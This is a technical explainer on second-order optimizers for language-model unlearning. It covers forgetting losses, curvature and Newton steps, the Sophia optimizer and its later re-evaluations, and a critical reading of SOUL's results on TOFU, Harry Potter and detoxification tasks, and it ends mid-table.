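# Second-order optimizers for language-model unlearning

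## Forgetting losses, curvature and the Newton step

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had been trained without some of its data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, but a model that has memorized someone's records can still reproduce them after the company deletes the originals. Authors and publishers have raised a similar complaint about copyrighted text, and some safety researchers want to remove weapon-building knowledge from models before release.

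The reliable way to unlearn data is to retrain the model from scratch without it. For a large language model, this takes far too much compute to repeat for every request, so most research studies approximate unlearning, which trains the existing weights a little further on a specially designed objective and aims to end up close to the model that retraining would have given. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should disappear, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

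Write θ for the vector of all the model's weights and π_θ(y|x) for the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The ordinary prediction loss is ℓ = −log π_θ(y|x), which is small when the right answer has high probability. Most fine-tuning approaches to unlearning minimize an objective that Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, write as

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ).

The retain loss is usually the prediction loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much it counts. Most research has focused on the forget loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns this objective's gradient into a change in the weights. It got little attention until Jia and colleagues replaced the usual first-order optimizers with one derived from Sophia, a second-order method built for pretraining.

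### Four forgetting losses

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest. It reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

L_GA = −E_forget[ℓ] = E_forget[log π_θ(y|x)].

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GradDiff = −E_forget[ℓ] + λ E_retain[ℓ].

Preference optimization (PO) drops the ascent. It trains the model to give a substitute answer y′ to forget-set questions, typically a refusal:

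L_PO = E_forget[−log π_θ(y′|x)] + λ E_retain[ℓ].

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" for y′. They ran GA, GradDiff and PO as baselines and judged all three weak.

GA is flawed because its loss has no lower bound. Its gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − π_θ. For an answer the model has memorized, π_θ is near 1 and the gradient is tiny. As the model forgets, the gradient grows towards its maximum and stays there, so GA pushes hardest against answers the model has already forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. In its experiments on the easiest TOFU task, GA reached its best forgetting score at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated drastically. If GA continues long enough, the model outputs gibberish on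 every prompt.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current model with the original one, π_ref:

L_NPO = (2/β) E_forget[log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)].

This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the GA gradient with a weight on each example:

∇L_GA = E_forget[∇log π_θ]

∇L_NPO = E_forget[W ∇log π_θ], with W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so W is 1 and NPO and GA take the same first step. Suppose unlearning then lowers the log-likelihood ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) for an answer to −50. A fifty-token answer reaches this value when each token becomes about 2.7 times less likely. With β = 0.1, which *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also uses, the ratio raised to the power β is e^−5, or about 0.0067, and W is about 0.013. The answer now contributes roughly a seventy-fifth of what it would under GA. As β goes to zero, W approaches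 1 and NPO reduces to GA.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression under plain gradient descent, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO uses no curvature. It shortens each example's gradient without changing its direction, although reweighting the examples changes the direction of the averaged gradient somewhat. So a large improvement in unlearning has already come from controlling how far the model moves.

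### The gradient, the Hessian and the Newton step

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope with one shared learning rate η, so the weights θ become θ − ηg. A rate small enough for the steepest directions may be far too small for the shallow ones.

Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of weights. The loss surface bends upward like a bowl along directions of positive curvature and downward like a dome along directions of negative curvature. Where the curvature is zero, the surface is flat or slopes evenly.

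Newton's method uses the gradient and the Hessian to build a quadratic model of the loss near the current weights:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If all the curvature is positive, this model has one minimum, at δ = −H⁻¹g, and the Newton step moves directly to it. The step is short in sharply curved directions and long in gently curved ones. If the loss is exactly quadratic, one Newton step reaches its minimum, with no learning rate to choose. More generally, an optimizer can step by −ηB⁻¹g, where η is the learning rate and the matrix B is called the preconditioner. Setting B to the identity matrix gives gradient descent, and setting it to H gives Newton's method.

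The exact Newton step is infeasible for a language model because the Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10^19 entries. Flat directions are also a problem, because dividing by a curvature near zero produces an enormous step. Suppose the slope is 0.001 along two directions, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 0.000001. The Newton step moves 0.0001 along the curved direction and 1,000 along the flat one. Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that second-order methods have to stay within the region where the quadratic model is accurate. A step of 1,000 lands far outside that region.

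The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature before dividing, so the step becomes −(H + γI)⁻¹g. With γ = 0.01, the move along the flat direction shrinks from 1,000 to about 0.1, while the move along the curved direction hardly changes. Language models need damping. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the Hessian of a Llama-2 model trained on TOFU and found that most of its curvature was close to zero and some was negative. To make every direction safe, γ has to exceed the size of the most negative curvature.

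When the damping γ is much larger than the curvature, the step is close to −g/γ, which is gradient descent with learning rate 1/γ. The choice of γ therefore affects both the length of the step and how much it depends on curvature.

### Cheaper and safer stand-ins for the Hessian

A different way round negative curvature is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The network turns weights into logits (raw scores for each possible next token), and the loss turns logits into a number. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, then

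G = E[Jᵀ H_z J].

For the usual language-model loss, H_z never has negative curvature, so G never does either. G omits the network's own curvature, weighted by the model's prediction errors. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between G and the Hessian by the size of those errors, so the approximation is best on data the model fits well. G can still be zero or nearly zero along many directions, so methods that invert it need damping.

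For these losses, we can also compute G by sampling many answers from the model's own predictions, multiplying the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its own transpose, and averaging the results. A shortcut is to use the true training answer instead of a random one and keep only the square of each weight's gradient. This gives the squared-gradient estimate, also known as the diagonal empirical Fisher, which adds almost no computation because training computes the gradient anyway.

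This substitution can cause problems because, as Kunstner and colleagues and Martens argue, squared gradients computed with true labels do not in general capture curvature. For example, if a model with a single yes-or-no output gives probability p to the true answer, the squared gradient with respect to its logit is (1 − p)², while the curvature is p(1 − p).

| Probability p of the true answer | Squared gradient | Curvature |
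|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (memorized) | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 (forgotten) | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

Unlearning by gradient ascent moves an example down this table. As an estimate of the curvature, the squared gradient is 99 times too small when the example is memorized and 99 times too large once the model has forgotten it. An optimizer that divides by the squared gradient will therefore take long steps at the beginning and short ones at the end, for reasons that have little to do with the shape of the loss. These step sizes might still help unlearning. If the answers are sampled from the model instead, the average squared gradient is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is exactly the curvature.

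### Unlearning in one step

Curvature entered unlearning through influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point had counted for less. To remove the forget set, one computes

θ_new ≈ θ_0 + H⁻¹ Σ_forget ∇ℓ,

where θ_0 is the trained model and H is the Hessian of the total training loss at θ_0. This is the one-shot influence update: a single uphill step on the forget set, with the training loss's curvature as preconditioner. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, derive a general form of it next to a first-order version without H. Their first-order update needs an unlearning rate, which they tune by measuring how well the data has gone. The second-order update needs no such rate, since the inverse Hessian fixes the length of the step.

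The formula assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, which makes the Hessian invertible and the minimum unique. It estimates how the minimum shifts when the forget examples lose a small part of their weight, then extrapolates linearly to removing them entirely. For large models, the inverse Hessian is also an estimate. Deep networks break the convexity assumption, and Warnecke and colleagues offer no guarantees for them. Jia and colleagues add that the method was not state of the art even for image models. They hoped that many small corrected steps would handle errors that one large step cannot.

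### Why Newton's method runs backwards on a forgetting loss

Repeating the step is less straightforward than it sounds. Take a model with one weight θ and a training loss on the forget set of ½aθ², with a positive. The memorized optimum is at θ = 0. Gradient ascent minimizes the negative of this loss, −½aθ², whose gradient is −aθ and whose curvature is −a. An exact Newton step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature:

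θ − (−aθ)/(−a) = θ − θ = 0.

An exact Newton step on the gradient ascent (GA) objective is identical to one on the original training loss, so it teaches the model the forget set. Negating the loss flips the sign of both the gradient and the Hessian, and the two minus signs cancel in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, the negated loss is a dome with the memorized optimum at the top, and Newton's method steps to the top because the slope is zero there.

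Adding a retain loss with curvature b along the same direction gives GradDiff a curvature of λb − a, so the Newton step still goes the wrong way when λb is smaller than a. NPO also starts with negative curvature. For the yes-or-no model above, at p = 0.99 and β = 0.1, its curvature at the first step is about −0.0099, nearly the same as GA's. PO mostly avoids this problem because it minimizes an ordinary prediction loss on new answers, although the network's nonlinearity can still produce negative curvature.

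If the step divides by +a instead of −a, it becomes θ + aθ/a = 2θ, which doubles the weight's distance from the memorized optimum. A curvature-aware forgetting method therefore has to choose which loss to take its curvature from and make sure that curvature stays positive. The influence update uses the curvature of the whole training loss. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, ascend the forget-set gradient and divide by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix of the retain set, so that the model moves furthest where retained behaviour is least sensitive. Bui and colleagues avoid ascent and take their Newton steps on the retain loss. A squared-gradient estimate is positive whatever the sign of the loss, which removes the danger of returning to the optimum, but it doesn't show whether the surface curves up or down.

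### Three benchmarks

*K-Bench* (2026) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the benchmarks that dominate unlearning evaluation.

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model could only have learned about them from fine-tuning, and training a comparison model on the retained authors alone takes little compute.

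TOFU's measure of success, forget quality, uses that comparison model. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a paraphrased right answer. They compare the unlearned model's ratios with the comparison model's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a high value means that the test did not detect a clear difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one very bad result sharply lowers the score.

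A p-value is an awkward measure because it depends on the number of questions. The task of forgetting 1% of the authors has 40 questions, so the two distributions can differ by about 0.3 at their widest gap before the p-value drops below 0.05. The 10% task has 400 questions, which lowers that limit to about 0.1. A low forget quality can also mean that the model forgot too much, because both a badly damaged model and an untouched one differ from a retrained model.

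MUSE tests the removal of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including verbatim recall, factual knowledge and whether an outsider could detect that the model was once trained on the text. Shi and colleagues point out that models that forget too much also fail this last test, because an abnormally high loss on a passage reveals the earlier training.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced about 4,000 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlearning should lower a model's accuracy on these questions while preserving it elsewhere. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, the standard test model picked up this knowledge in its general training, without separate fine-tuning on the forget data, so retraining a model for comparison would take a lot of compute.

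### Curvature or step size

Adam, the usual optimizer in this field, already rescales each weight's step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore leaves its steps almost unchanged, as Zhang and colleagues note when they vary their loss weights. This makes the nominal learning rate a poor guide to the effective step size (how far the weights actually move), especially when comparing optimizers that rescale differently.

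A second-order optimizer differs from Adam in two ways. It uses curvature information to redistribute movement among the weights, and it usually changes the total distance they move. In ordinary training, a moderate difference in distance often has little effect on the final model because both runs settle towards low loss. GA does not settle in this way. If it produces its best model at the sixth step and a ruined one soon afterwards, two optimizers could follow much the same path and still end with very different models, because one had moved the weights further when the run stopped. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that dividing by squared gradients might also work because it shortens steps for weights whose gradients are noisy from batch to batch.

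When a second-order optimizer causes more forgetting than Adam and damages the model less, there are at least two possible explanations. The curvature estimate may have moved the weights in directions that do less harm to retained behaviour. Or the damping, clipping and learning rate may have produced a better step length, which Adam could have matched with tuning.

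## Sophia, the clipped second-order optimizer built for pretraining

Sophia combines a curvature estimate with a hard limit on how far each weight can move, so either one could explain its results. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Sophia* (2023) for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. They wanted a second-order method that adds almost no computation and still goes downhill when the curvature is negative. They aimed to outperform AdamW, the standard version of Adam for language models, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

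### The update

Sophia treats every weight separately. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of text and add it to a running average, the momentum: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, with β₁ = 0.96.
2. On every tenth step, make a new estimate ĥ of the Hessian's diagonal and add it to a second running average: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ, with β₂ = 0.99. On the other nine steps, reuse the old h.
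3. Shrink the weights slightly, as AdamW does.
4. Move the weights: θ ← θ − η·clip(m/max(γh, ε), 1).

The diagonal holds one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss's slope with respect to that weight changes when only that weight moves. The clip function changes numbers below −1 to −1 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged, so no weight can move more than η in one step, apart from the shrinkage.

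The constant γ sets the point at which a weight reaches this limit. If |m| is smaller than γh, the weight moves by (η/γ)·m/h, which is a diagonal Newton step with learning rate η/γ. If |m| is larger than γh, the weight moves by η. With γ = 0.05 and h = 0.1, for example, the cutoff is at |m| = 0.005. A weight with m = 0.001 moves by 0.2η, while weights with m = 0.01 and m = 10 both move by η. Lowering γ makes more weights reach the limit, which stays at η.

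The constant ε is tiny (10⁻¹²) and prevents division by zero. It also handles negative curvature: when h is negative, max(γh, ε) equals ε, so m/ε is enormous and is clipped to 1 or −1. The weight then moves downhill by η, whereas Newton's method would move it uphill. On a gradient ascent loss, that uphill step would return the weight to the memorized optimum instead of moving it away.

Clipping also limits the damage from a bad curvature estimate, so Sophia can use a noisy estimate that is up to nine steps old.

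Both running averages start at zero, and Sophia, unlike Adam, doesn't correct for this. Since h approaches its proper value much more slowly than m, Sophia underestimates the curvature at first. If the gradient and curvature stay constant, m reaches 98% of its proper value after 100 steps, while h reaches only about 10%. The ratio m/h is then about ten times too large, so many more weights hit the limit. This phase is a small part of a pretraining run of 100,000 steps, but a large part of a fine-tuning run of a few hundred.

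### Two estimates of the diagonal

Hutchinson's estimator draws a vector u of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplies the Hessian by u, and multiplies the result by u again, entry by entry. For weight i this gives

ĥ_i = H_ii u_i² + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij u_i u_j.

On average, u_i² is 1 and u_i u_j is 0 for i ≠ j, so only the diagonal entry H_ii remains. Hu can be computed without storing H, because it is the gradient of the number gᵀu. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative.

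The Gauss-Newton-Bartlett (GNB) estimator aims at the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix instead. For each input in a batch of B examples, it samples an answer from the model's own predictions. It then computes the batch's average gradient ĝ as though the sampled answers were the correct ones, and returns

ĥ = B · ĝ ⊙ ĝ,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

Two identities from the statistician M. S. Bartlett justify this. When the answers are sampled from the model itself, the average squared gradient with respect to the logits equals the curvature, as it did for the yes-or-no model above, and the average gradient is zero. Standard software returns only a batch's average gradient, and squaring it produces cross terms between different examples as well as the squares we want. Because each example's gradient averages to zero over sampled answers, the cross terms do too, and the factor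 B restores the right scale.

With the true labels, both identities fail, so the cross terms no longer cancel. If the examples' gradients for a weight share a component μ, the cross terms add (B − 1)μ² to the estimate. A large batch whose gradients all have the same sign for that weight can therefore give a high curvature estimate even if the loss isn't sharply curved there.

GNB therefore needs an extra backward pass, the computation that turns a loss into a gradient. The training step has already run one for the loss on the true labels, but the sampled labels define a different loss with a different gradient. Liu and colleagues limit the added computation by running the extra pass every tenth step on half of the batch. On a model with 770 million parameters, the average step took 3.42 seconds, compared with 3.25 for AdamW. They call the two versions Sophia-H (Hutchinson) and Sophia-G (GNB).

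### A loss with two weights

To motivate the design, Liu and colleagues use a toy loss that is the sum of two parts:

L₁(θ₁) = 8(θ₁ − 1)²(1.3θ₁² + 2θ₁ + 1)

L₂(θ₂) = ½(θ₂ − 4)².

The lowest point is at (1, 4), where the curvature is 68.8 along θ₁ and 1 along θ₂. L₁ also has a local maximum at θ₁ = 0, with negative curvature around it. The table shows several methods started at (0.2, 0), using their formula with exact gradients and curvature and no momentum. Sign descent moves every weight by η against the sign of its slope, regardless of steepness.

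| Method | Position after four steps | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 1/68.8 | (0.73, 0.23) | θ₂ takes about 315 steps in all to get within 0.04 of its target |
| Sign descent, η = 1 | (0.2, 4) | θ₁ jumps between 0.2 and 1.2 forever |
| Sign descent, η = 0.1 | (0.6, 0.4) | Arrives at (1, 4) after 40 steps in all |
| Newton's method | (0, 4) | Stays there, at the top of L₁ |
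| Sophia, η = γ = 1 | (1.00, 4) | Stays at the minimum |

Gradient descent has to use a learning rate small enough for θ₁, so it makes slow progress along θ₂. Newton's method reaches the minimum in θ₂ in one step but moves θ₁ to the local maximum, because the curvature at θ₁ = 0.2 is negative (about −28). Adam behaves much like sign descent on this loss. Without its running averages, Adam divides each gradient by its absolute value, leaving only the sign, as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) points out.

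Sophia's first step along θ₁ is clipped and goes from 0.2 to 1.2, overshooting the minimum. The curvature at 1.2 is about 118, and dividing by it shrinks the next step to 0.16. Along θ₂, Sophia takes the same four steps as sign descent with η = 1, so its whole advantage over that method is along θ₁, where dividing by the curvature stops the bouncing. Curvature therefore helps here mainly by making it safe to set a high limit on step size, which lets θ₂ reach its target quickly.

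This loss also suits Sophia because its sharp and flat directions line up with single weights. Suppose instead that the Hessian has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.99 in both off-diagonal entries. The curvature is then 1.99 when the two weights move together and 0.01 when they move in opposite directions, but dividing by the diagonal changes nothing because both entries are 1. Liu and colleagues prove that, on a strictly convex loss, a simplified Sophia converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the ratio of largest to smallest curvature. This simplified version uses the full Hessian and clips along its eigenvectors, since a diagonal preconditioner can't guarantee such a rate in general.

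### Clipped weights take sign steps

A weight whose update hits the limit moves by η·sign(m), regardless of its curvature. Sophia is sign descent with momentum when every weight's update is clipped, and a diagonal Newton method when none is. An optimizer can therefore use either clipping or curvature without the other.

In Liu and colleagues' pretraining runs, the share of clipped weights rose to nearly 60%. They recommend tuning γ to keep this share between 50% and 90%. Each clipped weight moves by the full η and the others move less, so when 60% of weights are clipped, they account for at least 60% of the squared length of each step. Most of Sophia's movement in normal use is therefore sign descent.

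Sign steps are also longer than Adam's at the same learning rate η. Suppose a weight's gradient is almost all batch noise, with standard deviation σ. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, Adam's momentum is typically about 0.23σ in size. Adam divides it by roughly σ, so the weight typically moves about 0.23η. A clipped weight moves η, over four times as far.

The learning rates that Liu and colleagues found by grid search fit this estimate. They included Lion, an optimizer that takes only sign steps.

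| Model size | AdamW | Lion | Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.0006 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| 355 million parameters | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | 0.0004 |

Lion worked best at a quarter or a fifth of AdamW's learning rate. Sophia worked best at four to seven times Lion's rate, even though more than half of its weights were also taking sign steps. Judging by the toy loss, this may be because Sophia shortens the steps of the most sharply curved weights, which would otherwise become unstable first, and so allows a higher limit on the steps of the rest. If so, curvature does contribute to Sophia's performance in pretraining, partly by allowing longer steps.

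### Taking the optimizer apart

Liu and colleagues tested clipping and curvature separately. Clipping the momentum without dividing it by a curvature estimate already outperformed AdamW, and adding the GNB estimate improved the result further. Without clipping, training with the GNB estimate diverged when they refreshed it every five steps, so they had to refresh it every two.

A second experiment kept the clipping and changed the preconditioner. One variant used the squared-gradient estimate from the previous section, a running average of squared training gradients. Liu and colleagues searched for the best γ and updated all the estimates every ten steps. The squared-gradient variant did worse than GNB, which they note is consistent with Kunstner and colleagues' warning about true labels.

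This comparison is the best evidence in *Sophia* that the quality of the curvature estimate matters, because both variants clip and they differ mainly in where the labels come from. The comparison may understate the problem for unlearning, because squared gradients are least accurate for memorized and forgotten answers, as the yes-or-no example showed. A model in pretraining trains mostly on new text, and it seldom predicts the next word with as much confidence as a model that has memorized the answer.

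They also varied how often Sophia refreshes its curvature estimate, using a 30-million-parameter model. Refreshing at every step gave a lower loss for the same number of steps but added 50% to the computation. Refreshing every 100 steps was worse than every ten but still beat AdamW. Sophia apparently needs only a rough, fairly old estimate of the curvature, at least when the loss surface changes as slowly as it does in pretraining.

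### What remained of the twofold speed-up

The 2023 Sophia paper reported that the optimizer needed half as many steps as AdamW to reach the same validation loss on GPT-style models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Later comparisons have not reproduced this speedup.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, gave each optimizer a fixed computing budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours and made the learning rate decay fully by the end of it. They trained two older kinds of language model, BERT and T5, with Sophia-G and AdamW, and then fine-tuned them on standard tasks. These are the average scores after 24 hours:

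| Model and test | AdamW | Sophia |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE (language understanding) | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE (harder version) | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| T5, Super-Natural-Instructions (following instructions) | 39.5 | 34.1 |

Sophia was still no faster when Kaddour and colleagues gave both optimizers the same number of steps on BERT and did not count the computation used to estimate curvature, so that extra computation does not explain the gap. However, their Sophia runs had numerical problems. When they trained BERT in one common 16-bit number format, the loss broke down completely until they lowered the learning rate or changed the format. Sophia's GLUE scores also varied widely between random seeds. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

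Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Three of the four authors had also worked on Sophia. They tuned eleven optimizers, changing one setting at a time until no change noticeably lowered the final loss. Sophia did slightly worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better once the model or the dataset grew, with no significant speed-up below half a billion parameters. They used Sophia-H, the weaker version in the original experiments, so a small advantage for Sophia-G remains possible.

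Wen and colleagues trace the original result mainly to AdamW's low learning rate. Liu and colleagues had tuned this rate, but part of their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and Wen and colleagues found that full shuffling is crucial at high learning rates. The best peak rate for AdamW was 0.0006 on the original 125-million-parameter model and 0.008 on a similar model in the new study, about thirteen times higher. On a 100-million-parameter model, raising the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, matching the speed-up claimed for Sophia.

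This suggests that much of Sophia's lead came from step size. Sophia could safely take long steps and looked twice as good as AdamW in a setup where AdamW could not, but the lead mostly disappeared once AdamW could take them too. The finding that clipping alone beats AdamW may have the same weakness. When Wen and colleagues tuned both Lion and AdamW, Lion was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly better, so sign steps have no clear advantage over a well-tuned baseline.

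Their results do not rule out gains from richer curvature information. The fastest optimizers in the study, including Muon and Soap, all multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each weight's gradient separately. The best of them were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

Sophia sometimes reaches a lower loss than a tuned baseline. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW, Lion and Sophia separately for two model designs and found that all three performed roughly the same. Sophia had the lowest training and validation loss, Lion used the fewest GPU hours, and the models trained with AdamW did best on downstream tasks.

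Fine-tuning is closer to unlearning than pretraining is, but there is less evidence about how Sophia performs in it. *FLeX* (2026) compares Sophia with AdamW for fine-tuning Code Llama-7B on competitive programming problems. Sophia kept the validation loss lower throughout, but the two fine-tuned models solved about the same share of problems on the first attempt.

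## SOUL: Adam against Sophia on three unlearning tasks

Jia and colleagues applied Sophia to unlearning in SOUL (second-order unlearning; EMNLP 2024). They kept the existing forgetting losses but minimized them with Sophia instead of AdamW. On TOFU with the GradDiff loss, the model still answered 72.75% of forget-set questions correctly after unlearning with AdamW, but only 10.25% with Sophia. They began their argument for trying Sophia with the one-shot influence update.

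### From one influence update to many steps

Give each training example i an importance w_i, and let θ(w) be the model weights that minimize the total loss Σ w_i ℓ_i. With every importance at 1, this is the trained model θ_0. With the forget set's importances at 0, it is the retrained model. The gradient of the total loss is zero at any minimum, and differentiating that condition with respect to w_i gives

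H (dθ/dw_i) + ∇ℓ_i = 0, so dθ/dw_i = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.

Lowering w_i from 1 to 0 therefore shifts the weights by about +H⁻¹∇ℓ_i. Adding up these shifts over the forget set gives the influence update.

Jia and colleagues noticed that this update has the same form as a Newton step, so an optimizer could repeat it with a fresh gradient and curvature estimate each time.

The argument is suggestive, but it covers only the first step. The derivation assumes that the total training gradient is zero, which is no longer true once the weights have moved. It also implies a stopping point, because an example's importance can't fall below 0. An iterated method that followed the derivation would lower the forget set's importance a little, minimize the loss again, and repeat until the importance reached 0. SOUL instead applies the full forgetting loss for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the forget set),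 so the influence argument gives no reason to expect SOUL to end near the retrained model.

### The algorithm

At each step, SOUL computes the gradient of the unlearning loss and uses it to compute u, Sophia's clipped ratio of momentum to curvature. The algorithm has an ascent mode for forget data, θ ← θ + ηu, and a descent mode for retain data, θ ← θ − ηu.

Both modes use the gradient of the whole GradDiff objective, whose forget term already has a minus sign. If the ascent mode added the step instead of subtracting it, the two sign reversals would cancel and the model would relearn the forget set. "Ascent" therefore only makes sense here as increasing the ordinary prediction loss on the forget data, which descending the GradDiff objective already does.

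PO minimizes both of its terms, so it has no ascent mode. Jia and colleagues say that SOUL is the same as Sophia in this case. In practice, SOUL runs Sophia on a standard unlearning loss.

Sophia adds little time or memory use because it uses the squared gradient as its curvature estimate. On TOFU, GradDiff took 30 minutes with both AdamW and Sophia, and NPO took 32 minutes with AdamW and 35 with Sophia. Memory use differed by less than 0.1%.

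### Three tasks and their tests

The TOFU experiments used a LLaMA2-7B chat model that had learned about all 200 invented authors. The forget set was the benchmark's largest, with 400 questions about 20 of them.

The second task was to remove the text of the Harry Potter books. Jia and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and OPT-1.3B on the whole series. Their forget set was 200 passages of up to 512 tokens, and their retain set was C4, a large collection of web text. To test the result, they gave the model the first 100 or 300 tokens of an excerpt and compared its continuation with the book. One measure was BLEU, which counts short word sequences that the two texts share.

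The third task, detoxification, started from unmodified models. The forget set was 200 harmful responses from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and C4 was again the retain set. An automatic classifier then scored how toxic the model's answers were. This task is closer to changing a model's behaviour than to removing the influence of known training data, and retraining gives no reference point for it.

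On TOFU, Jia and colleagues converted the model's answer into a numerical summary of its meaning, and counted the answer as accurate if this summary was closer to the true answer than to several wrong ones. They also used ROUGE-L, which here measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

### Large gains with GradDiff, small ones with PO

These are the accuracies on TOFU:

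| Loss and optimizer | Forget set | Retain set | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.25% | 85.75% | 89.00% | 86.32% |
| One-shot influence update | 84.25% | 86.00% | 85.00% | 83.76% |
| GA, AdamW | 66.25% | 63.25% | 42.00% | 76.92% |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.75% | 76.50% | 71.00% | 79.49% |
| GradDiff, Sophia | 10.25% | 72.25% | 78.00% | 82.05% |
| PO, AdamW | 37.00% | 82.75% | 90.00% | 84.62% |
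| PO, Sophia | 28.75% | 82.75% | 90.00% | 86.32% |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 80.75% | 85.00% | 82.91% |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.00% | 81.25% | 89.00% | 85.47% |

With GradDiff, Sophia's model got 250 more forget-set questions wrong than AdamW's. It lost about four points on retained authors but did better on real authors and world facts. With PO, the difference was 33 questions out of 400. Accuracy on the retain set did not change, but its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.91 to 0.81, so the model reproduced less of the retained answers' wording.

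NPO ended at 16.00% with both optimizers, which is probably as low as this measure can usefully go. TOFU supplies five wrong answers for each question. If Jia and colleagues compared each output with all five and the true answer, meaningless text would be closest to the true answer about one time in six, or 17%. A score of 10.25% then wouldn't show more forgetting than 16.00%, because the difference would depend on which answers happened to be closest to the model's output.

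The NPO rows also show that a model trained with AdamW can forget the data well. With AdamW, changing the loss from GradDiff to NPO lowered forget accuracy from 72.75% to 16.00% and improved every retained score. This is about as much forgetting as Sophia produced with GradDiff, with better retention.

Even with GradDiff and GA, AdamW could have gone much further, because unlearning does not normally stop at 66% when the loss has no lower bound. Maini and colleagues ran their TOFU baselines with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and their models began to output gibberish after only two epochs. For SOUL, Jia and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for GradDiff and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for GA. The learning rates aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different batch sizes, but AdamW probably moved the weights too little in the SOUL runs to cause much forgetting.

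### Why the one-shot update failed

The one-shot influence update lowered forget accuracy only from 85.25% to 84.25%, and ROUGE-L on the forget set only from 0.98 to 0.96. Jia and colleagues attribute these small changes to the update's static nature and "lack of optimization power", and treat the result as support for taking many steps.

The update may have changed so little because it was too short. In theory the inverse Hessian sets the length of the step, but in a large model the length also depends on the damping and on the method used to approximate the inverse. Jia and colleagues do not report either for this experiment or show the result of making the same update several times longer.

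McKinney and colleagues found that one Gauss-Newton step, with a tuned length and a richer curvature estimate than a diagonal one, beat earlier methods on both forget quality and model utility on TOFU. A single step can therefore work on this benchmark, and the single-step failure in SOUL is specific to the update that Jia and colleagues computed.

### The two optimizers had different settings

Jia and colleagues chose the learning rate and the retain weight λ by grid search, separately for each optimizer. These are the settings behind the TOFU results:

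| Loss | Learning rate, AdamW | Learning rate, Sophia | λ, AdamW | λ, Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 2 |
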